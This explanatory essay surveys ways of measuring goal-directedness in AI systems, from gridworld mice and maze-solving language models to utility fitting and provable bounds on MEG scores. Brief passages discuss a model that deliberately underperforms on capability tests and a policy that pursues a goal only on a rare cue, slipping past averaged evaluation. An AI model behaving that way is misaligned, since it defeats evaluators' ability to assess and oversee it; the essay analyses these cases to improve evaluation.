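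The score separated willingness from performance. No model was perfect at the combined task of planning and building, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on it because they built about as well as expected from their results on separate tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the others at the combined task, so their scores were lower.

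Conversation length wasn't the main cause of the shortfall. Long conversations tend to make language models less accurate, but when the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task on their own. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, but encouragement didn't eliminate the shortfall.

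The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This consistency matters because the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, and Everitt and colleagues hope that scores on those tasks also indicate something about how a model behaves on others.

The repair depends on the separate tests revealing what a model can do. If the stronger model in the example also underperformed on those tests, its apparent limit might fall from 17.4 to 16.2, and its score would rise from 0.42 to 0.83. A model that underperformed equally on all tasks would look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, and their results support this for these models. But the assumption would be risky for a model that deliberately underperformed on capability tests.

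They also assume that the model understands how the parts fit together, since a model that planned badly because it didn't understand this would appear not to be trying. Judging from their logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood, though most of the tasks had to include a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Companies often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity quite effectively.

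Participants in the *GDM paper* discussion noted that the best models already score above 95 per cent, so these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. One asked how the two-block task could have a score, since it seems to have only one part. The simulation supplies the other part by assuming that a model at full capability always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

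### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* returns to grids. Raghu Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map showing its position, the walls and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with obstacle densities from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze with only one route between any two squares).

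The model took a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Obstacles made a bigger difference than grid size, as the second column of this table shows. The other columns concern a map that the researchers decoded from the model's activations.

| Obstacle density | Moves that are best on the true map | Moves that are best on the decoded map | Mistakes that are best moves on the decoded map |
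|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | none made |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Mazes are harder, so the decline doesn't show that the model is less goal-directed in them. The researchers also had to run the model at its lowest reasoning setting, because at higher settings it often failed to finish reasoning about the large, crowded grids. Distinguishing lower goal-directedness from lower ability would require something like the separate tests that Everitt and colleagues used.

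Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's success or accuracy. These changes are a good test for simple habits, since reflecting a grid would change the performance of a mouse that always goes right. The model evidently had no strong habit of that kind.

When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Accuracy was 97.2 per cent, and 75 per cent of the non-optimal moves went towards the key, so only about one move in fifty was a detour towards it.

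In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, a preference that a utility function rewarding only the goal can't predict. Adding a small reward for the key would improve an observer's predictions by 0.06 nats per run, which is hard to notice in a few runs but adds up to about 6 nats over a hundred.

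Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because even when the grid had no door, it explained how keys open doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening one.

### Looking for the map inside the model

A move that looks wrong on the true map may be sensible if the model's internal representation of the map is inaccurate. To check, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's activations. The better kind of probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

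On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes were best moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That's plausible, but the percentage is highest in fairly open grids, where two moves are often equally good and a mistake is more likely to match the decoded map by chance. Overall, the decoded map predicted the model's moves less accurately than the true map did (82.5 per cent against 86.9 per cent). Allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded map's accuracy above the true map's, but probably partly because more moves then counted as correct.

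Other probes tested for plans by trying to decode the model's upcoming moves. A probe decoded the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. Longer plans were harder to decode. The best probe got five moves in a row right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because paths often run straight for several squares.

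A network doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from it. To test this, the researchers copied in activations from a run where the model or the goal was in a different position. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at every layer always did. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) had more success with language models writing code in several steps. It traces a goal-like signal to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Changing what the model reads through those heads redirected its next actions, even in a different programming language. So at least some goals have an identifiable internal cause, contrary to what Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment suggested.

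### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

All the studies so far gave the system a goal or assumed a distribution of goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, instead asks language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tests whether one utility function can account for the answers. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which studies how a model's preferences change with the context of its use, Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 written outcomes. They fitted a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome has a utility, random noise is added to both utilities at each comparison, and the outcome with the higher resulting value is chosen. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices.

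Fitting utilities to pairwise choices is close to MEG for an unknown utility function. In a single two-way choice, both the fitted model and the maximum entropy policy make the better option more likely as the gap in utility grows, and their curves have almost the same shape. The fit isn't trivial, because 500 utilities have to account for 124,750 possible pairs.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and smaller sets of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Assigning 94.4 per cent confidence to each of those predictions would give a gain of 0.48 nats per choice over a coin toss, out of a possible 0.69. This is probably the closest thing to a MEG score for recent language models.

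It overstates the case for goals in two ways. The outcomes are hypothetical, so a model's answer affects only its own text, and MacDermott and colleagues warned against scoring a language model on its text. The coin toss is also a weak baseline. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets, every outcome was a number of lives saved in some group, such as a religion or an animal species, so the rule "pick the larger number" might predict many of the choices without any other information about what the model values.

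*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenges the assumption of a single utility function. If random noise were the only source of inconsistency, a model that preferred A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 80 per cent of the time would have to prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. Seven open models broke this rule far more than noise could explain. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

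In many cases, the researchers predicted a model's answers better by assuming that it has several consistent orderings and picks one at random for each answer. Describing Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas took only one ordering, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five. But OLMo 3 7B's answers also took nearly five when it ranked American cities by population, which has only one correct ordering. The extra orderings there must reflect something like different mistakes, and some of those in the moral dilemmas may not be values either.

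These results are compatible with the 94.4 per cent, because a single ranking can predict most choices and still fail a strict statistical test, and because the two studies used different outcomes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues' *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies of another kind, but it asked six models to estimate somebody else's preferences as numbers, such as how much a person would pay for a flight or a hotel.

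Zhou and Ackerman then ran a more revealing experiment, based on the idea that a model that has an outcome as a goal should work harder to bring it about. They asked the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their work won a competition. In one version the model had ranked the outcome highly, and in the other it had ranked it low. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

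| What changed in the prompt | How often the panel preferred the altered version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to any model's work on any task. The models had room to improve, because a direct appeal for effort worked, and they weren't ignoring the consequences, because a harmful cause led to worse work. They might still have given little weight to a fictional sponsor's promise. But the fitted utilities predict how models answer questions about preferences and so far fail to predict how well they work, which they ought to predict too. That weakens the case for attributing a goal to the models, since a goal ought to account for varied behaviour.

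### The missing calculation

Nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a current large language model. Nobody seems to have applied the agent–device comparison to one either, though that is less certain. Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but measure accuracy instead. MEG would be hard to apply to open-ended conversation because it requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, which in this case includes people.

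A grid has no such obstacle, and the published accuracies allow a rough estimate. In the densest mazes, each square has exactly one best move, and GPT-OSS-20B took it 66.6 per cent of the time. An observer who expected this accuracy and treated the other three moves as equally likely mistakes would gain 0.38 nats per step over random guessing. After ten steps, the goal hypothesis would be about 45 times as probable as random movement.

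The result could look very different against a stronger baseline than uniformly random moves. Many squares in such a maze have only two exits. If the model never walked into walls, the rule "leave by a random exit" would predict its moves better by 0.69 nats at each of those squares, without mentioning a goal. Adding the assumption that the model picks the right exit two-thirds of the time would improve the prediction by less than 0.06 nats more. The recorded moves would show how often the model hit a wall. Each grid has at most 225 squares, so an ordinary laptop could compute the actual MEG scores with soft value iteration.

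## What can be proved about a trained policy's score

A MEG score for a trained network could support two kinds of claim. A lower bound means that the policy is directed at some utility function by at least a given number of nats. An evaluator can prove this with one example, by naming a utility function and showing how well it predicts the policy. An upper bound means that no utility function in a certain class predicts the policy better than random guessing by more than a given number of nats. To prove this, the evaluator must account for every utility function in the class, including those nobody has thought of.

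Safety arguments usually need upper bounds. Before releasing a content recommender, a company would like to know that the recommender isn't trying to shift users' opinions in any direction, and learning that it pursues clicks doesn't settle that. But when the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm returns the best one its search has found, so the resulting score is only a lower bound. A score near zero could mean that the recommender has no such goal or that the search was poor. Under universal priors, the Bayesian comparison does put an upper bound on the odds for an agent, but that bound is the same for every system.

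### One utility function, chosen in advance

For a single named utility function in a known MDP, both kinds of bound are easy to get because MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. Any proof about the expected utility is therefore also a proof about the score.

Suppose the corridor mouse gets the cheese in 800 of 1,000 independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an average over independent trials is likely to stray from the true average. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the two differ by at most

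√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

with a confidence of 95 per cent. The mouse's true success rate is therefore between 0.757 and 0.843. A mouse with success rate p scores ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so its MEG is between 0.139 and 0.258 nats. Hoeffding's inequality is rather cautious, and an exact binomial calculation narrows the range to about 0.16 to 0.23.

The upper bound is no harder to prove than the lower one. If the mouse had found the cheese in exactly 500 of the 1,000 trials, its score would be at most 0.0037 nats with the same confidence. The same bound would hold for every other utility function that depends only on the cheese, because each gives either the same score or zero.

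The interval relies on the mouse not learning between trials, the cheese turning up on each side as often as it will later, and the evaluator choosing the utility function before seeing the results. The interval widens with the range of possible utilities. In a 40-step CliffWorld, where each step earns between −10 and 10, a run's total could be anywhere from −400 to 400, so 1,000 runs would determine the average only to within 34 points. An evaluator who knows the policy and the grid should calculate the average exactly instead.

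### A bound for all utility functions at once

One upper bound holds for every class of utility functions, however large. Let π be the policy and m any model that an observer uses to predict it. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, in every situation s

Σ π(a | s) × ln [m(a | s) / π(a | s)] ≤ Σ [m(a | s) − π(a | s)] ≤ 0

where the sums run over the actions that the policy sometimes takes. This is Gibbs' inequality. No model can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, and their average log-probability is minus the policy's entropy. Subtracting the log-probability of random guessing gives

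MEG (any class) ≤ (highest possible entropy) − (entropy of the policy)

For the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on, the upper bound is 0.19 nats. The mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese equals that bound, so no other goal could predict its behaviour better, whatever variables the goal refers to.

An evaluator can compute this bound without a search or a list of goals. A trained network usually outputs the probability of each action, so the evaluator can calculate its entropy in each situation exactly and then average over situations. But the bound is useful only for fairly random policies. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation has zero entropy, so the bound is the highest score that any policy could get.

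Language models are close to that extreme. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words chooses each word with an entropy of 1 nat, which is about as unpredictable as a choice among three equally likely words. For 100 words, the bound is 982 nats out of a possible 1,082, so it rules out almost nothing. Engineers could lower the bound by making the model choose more of its words at random, but this would soon make the model useless.

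### Matching the averages

Better upper bounds exist if every utility function in the class is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the number of times a triangle reaches each of four balloons. Gleave and Toyer show that a maximum entropy model's average log-probability then depends on the policy only through the policy's average feature totals. Every model in the class therefore predicts two policies equally well if they have the same averages.

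Let q be any policy with the same feature averages as π. By Gibbs' inequality, no model predicts q with an average log-probability above minus q's entropy. No model in the class can do better than that on π either, so

MEG (weighted sums) ≤ (highest possible entropy) − (entropy of q)

The evaluator can choose q, and a more random q makes the bound smaller. Setting q = π gives the earlier bound.

The mouse that always goes right has zero entropy, so the earlier bound is 0.69 nats. But if the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, this mouse gets it half the time, as does a mouse that moves at random. Using the random mouse as q lowers the bound to zero, which proves that no utility function of the cheese predicts the always-right mouse at all. If the evaluator adds "ends up on the right" as a second feature, only a mouse that always goes right has the same averages, and the bound returns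 to 0.69.

The triangle that circled for 25 steps never reached a balloon. Suppose a policy that wanders at random but never steps on a balloon has an average entropy of 1.25 nats per move, out of a possible 1.39. Both policies average zero visits to each of the four balloons, so the triangle scores at most 3.4 nats for any weighted sum of balloon visits, compared with 34.7 under the earlier bound. Some of that 3.4 may be real, because a circling triangle avoids balloons more reliably than a random one.

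Finding the best weights and finding the most random matching policy are what mathematicians call dual problems. Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the score and any matching policy gives an upper bound, so an evaluator can work from both ends. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that for weighted sums the two ends meet. (Their theorem equates the best log-likelihood with the highest entropy. The first is never positive and the second never negative, so one of them needs a minus sign.)

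*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers a more complicated setting, in which several experts share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. It shows that when the experts sometimes act at random, the inequality still holds but the equality can fail. The inequality is enough to prove an upper bound, but without the equality, even the best upper bound might be well above the true score.

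Gleave and Toyer warn that their formula assumes the recorded movements follow the environment's true probabilities, which a finite sample won't do exactly. If the wind in CliffWorld blows in 35 per cent of the recorded steps instead of 30, some terms that should cancel no longer do. Gleave and Toyer consider the formula a reasonable approximation for large samples, but a proof would have to bound the error. If q's averages differ slightly from π's, the bound also increases by each mismatch times the weight on that feature, so the evaluator has to limit the size of the weights.

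### When the utility function is a neural network

Most of this breaks down if the class consists of neural networks, for two reasons.

Nobody knows how to find the best network with certainty. For non-linear rewards, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where small changes to the network make almost no difference. The number of steps it needs grows as the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Because a stationary point can be far from the best network, the result gives a lower bound on the score but not an upper bound.

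Checking every network isn't practical either. The utility function that MacDermott and colleagues used in CliffWorld has a hidden layer of 256 units, so it has at least 769 parameters. Trying every combination of just ten values for each parameter would take at least 10^769 runs.

On a small grid, we can prove an upper bound that holds for networks of any size. A table, which is a weighted sum of features, can hold any network's utilities for 40 squares, so an upper bound for all tables is also an upper bound for all networks. This method fails when there are too many states to list. It is also uninformative for a language model, whose state is the text so far, because a table can then reward the model's exact output, making the bound equal to the highest possible score.

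The other reason is that a sample has to be representative for every utility function in the class at once. Hoeffding's inequality covers one utility function chosen in advance. To cover N of them, the evaluator replaces ln(2/0.05) with ln(2N/0.05). With 1,000 trials and a million utility functions, the margin grows only from 0.043 to 0.094. A network with 1,000 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, represents at most 2^32,000 utility functions, and about six million trials would bring the margin for all of them back to 0.043.

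Six million trials are feasible in a simulator, but they guarantee only the accuracy of the expected utilities, and a small error in those can produce a large error in the score. In the left wing of the earlier maze, where only one sequence of ten turns leads to the cheese, a random mouse succeeds about once in a million runs. If an evaluator knows only that a mouse's success rate is below 0.043, the mouse's score could be as high as 0.42 nats. A large class of utility functions contains many like this one, which reward outcomes a random policy almost never achieves. A useful guarantee would have to bound the error in the scores across the whole class, and nobody seems to have proved one for MEG with neural utility functions.

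### Guarantees about which goal it is

A lower bound comes with a utility function. Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning gives strong reasons not to treat that function as the system's goal.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong an inferred reward function can be if the observer's assumptions are slightly off. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. For a broad range of models of behaviour, including the maximum entropy model, they prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can change the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1.

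Suppose one mouse gets the cheese 50.1 per cent of the time and another gets it 49.9 per cent of the time. Their policies are nearly identical, but the best-fitting utility function rewards cheese for the first mouse and penalises it for the second. MEG still gives both mice a score of about two millionths of a nat, so a small change in policy can reverse the inferred goal while barely changing the measured goal-directedness.

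A wrong assumption about how far ahead the system looks can be just as damaging. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so that a point on the next step is worth 0.99 now. The inferred reward function might include a bonus of 990,000 points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000,000 on the following step. Under the assumed discount factor these cancel exactly, so they don't affect the mouse's predicted behaviour and the observer has no reason to leave them out. If the real discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980,000 on arrival, and the mouse would gain 10,000 points from every visit under this reward function. A larger bonus and penalty can make the error as large as one likes, even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, or about how the environment works, can produce a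 reward function nearly unrelated to the true one.

The rationality parameter is an exception, because an observer who assumes the wrong value for it still infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions considered might rule some of them out, provided the true one is still included. But some error in the assumptions is close to inevitable. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the standard models of behaviour as well known to be wrong in most applications. An evaluator could therefore prove that some utility function in a class predicts a policy ten nats better than chance and still have no guarantee about the system's goal.

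### What a computer can check now

In a small MDP with known dynamics, a computer could check both lower and upper bounds. For a lower bound, the evaluator supplies a utility function and a value of the rationality parameter, and the computer repeats the backward pass of soft value iteration and averages the result. For an upper bound on weighted sums, the evaluator supplies a matching policy, and the computer calculates its feature averages and entropy. Both checks use ordinary arithmetic, with some care over rounding. Nobody appears to have published such a certificate for MEG, but researchers have done similar calculations for a related measure.

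Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted to tell intentional collisions from accidental ones. They use probabilistic model checking, a family of methods that calculate the exact probability of an event in an MDP. For a given outcome, they find the probability that the system reaches it, along with the probabilities for the best and the worst possible policies. Their intention quotient is

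[P(system) − P(worst)] / [P(best) − P(worst)]

so a quotient of 1 means that the system could not have done more to bring the outcome about. The denominator, which they call the scope of agency, shows how much the system's choices could matter.

In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' test case, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The MDP has about 120,000 states, and they analyzed it on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The car's quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because on that road the car had little influence over whether it hit the pedestrian. They require a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, so they varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution and averaged over the new scenarios. After they added 20 scenarios, the car passed both thresholds, which they took as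 evidence that it meant to hit the pedestrian. A second car had a quotient of 0.14, which counts as evidence against intention. A third car's quotient was still 0.53 after about a hundred scenarios, and they reached no verdict.

Unlike MEG, the quotient doesn't account for luck. In the maze with ten junctions, a mouse that finds the cheese once in 100 runs has a quotient of 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.25 for evidence of non-intentional behaviour, but it succeeds about 10,000 times as often as a random mouse. Its MEG is 0.08 nats per run, or 83 nats over 1,000 runs, which is overwhelming evidence that it isn't just guessing. The quotient may still be the better measure for deciding who is to blame for a collision, since a car that could easily have hit far more people probably wasn't trying to. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops the method further to assign responsibility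 after an autonomous system causes harm.

Such calculations can still be feasible when the policy is a neural network. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that their method needs the policy written as a rule for each state, so someone would have to translate the network first. With 120,000 states, they can do this by running the network once for each state and recording its output.

A large language model differs in the number of situations it can meet. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible texts of only 20 words, so nobody can run the model on all of them. A proof would have to use the network's weights to show something about every input at once. It would also need a correct model of the environment, which for a chatbot includes the people it talks to. Cano Córdoba and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation even for driving. Sampling avoids the need to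 cover every input, but it gives a weaker result, which holds with 95 per cent confidence for situations like those in the sample.

### One episode in a thousand

Even if an evaluator proved that no utility function in a very broad class gives a system a high score, the system could still pursue a goal in a few episodes, because the score is an average over episodes.

Consider a policy that makes 20 two-way choices in each episode. In 999 episodes out of 1,000 it chooses at random. In the remaining one, it notices some cue and makes all 20 choices optimally for some goal. By Gibbs' inequality, no class of utility functions can give it a score above

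20 × ln 2 / 1,000 = 0.014 nats

A mouse that makes one choice and finds the cheese 58 per cent of the time gets the same score. In episodes with the cue, however, the policy scores 13.9 nats, the maximum possible. If the system handles a million episodes a day, 1,000 of them contain the cue.

A low enough bound rules out some of these policies. If the class includes a utility function that rewards the 20 choices and is indifferent to everything else, the policy scores the full 0.014, so a proof that all scores are below 0.01 would exclude it. But the same proof would not exclude a policy that behaves this way in only one episode out of 1,400. The evaluator has to decide how rare such episodes must be, which depends on how much damage the system could do in 20 steps.

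The evaluator might also never see the cue. There is a 37 per cent chance that it doesn't appear in a test of 1,000 random episodes. Looking for the situation with the highest score, instead of taking an average, would catch the policy if the search covered the cue. But this requires going through all possible situations, which nobody can do for a large language model.

### The same policy somewhere new

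All these bounds apply to the environment where the evaluator tests the policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict about a system in a different environment, even knowing the system's goals.

The assumptions are generous. The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment, a condition called grounding. The observer sees the situations, the decisions and the resulting utility, but not the model.

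In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. For the 40 per cent of patients with a certain level of blood pressure, B always works and A works half the time. The system then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that holds blood pressure at this level. One would naturally expect the system to prefer B there.

That doesn't follow. The other 60 per cent of patients never had that blood pressure in the original environment, so the system could believe anything about how they would respond. It might believe that all of them would respond to A and none to B. It would then expect A to work for 80 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent, and choose A. Or it might believe the opposite, expect B to work for everyone and A for 20 per cent, and choose B. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen.

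Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer can be sure that the system won't choose A only if

P(this blood pressure and B works) + P(this blood pressure and A fails) > 1

where each probability comes from the original environment, under the treatment it mentions. The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. If the treatments worked equally well but this blood pressure were more common, the observer could rule out A once more than two-thirds of patients had it.

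The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. Each number is the lowest advantage in success rate that the system might expect one treatment to have over the other. The observer can rule out the inferior treatment only if the number is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes everyone's blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Same, but the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
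| Same as the first row, but the system pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown change gives 90% of patients this blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row allows a total error of 0.1 in the system's probabilities. In the third, the system counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover as successes, but the observer doesn't know how it counts the rest. The last row is an example of a general theorem that if the system learns that something has changed, and the observer has no information about how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

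This is a problem for high scores as well as low ones. A policy can get the highest possible MEG in the test environment, for a utility function that really is its goal, and an evaluator may still be unable to predict what it will do after a single drug is added. This case assumes perfect optimisation, and a real system with the same goal would be even harder to predict.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter if the observer has watched the system in several environments, each with different variables held fixed, and the system's model is correct in all of them. In the medical example, a trial that gave the blood-pressure drug to a random half of the patients would settle the question, because the system would then learn what each treatment does for everyone at that blood pressure.
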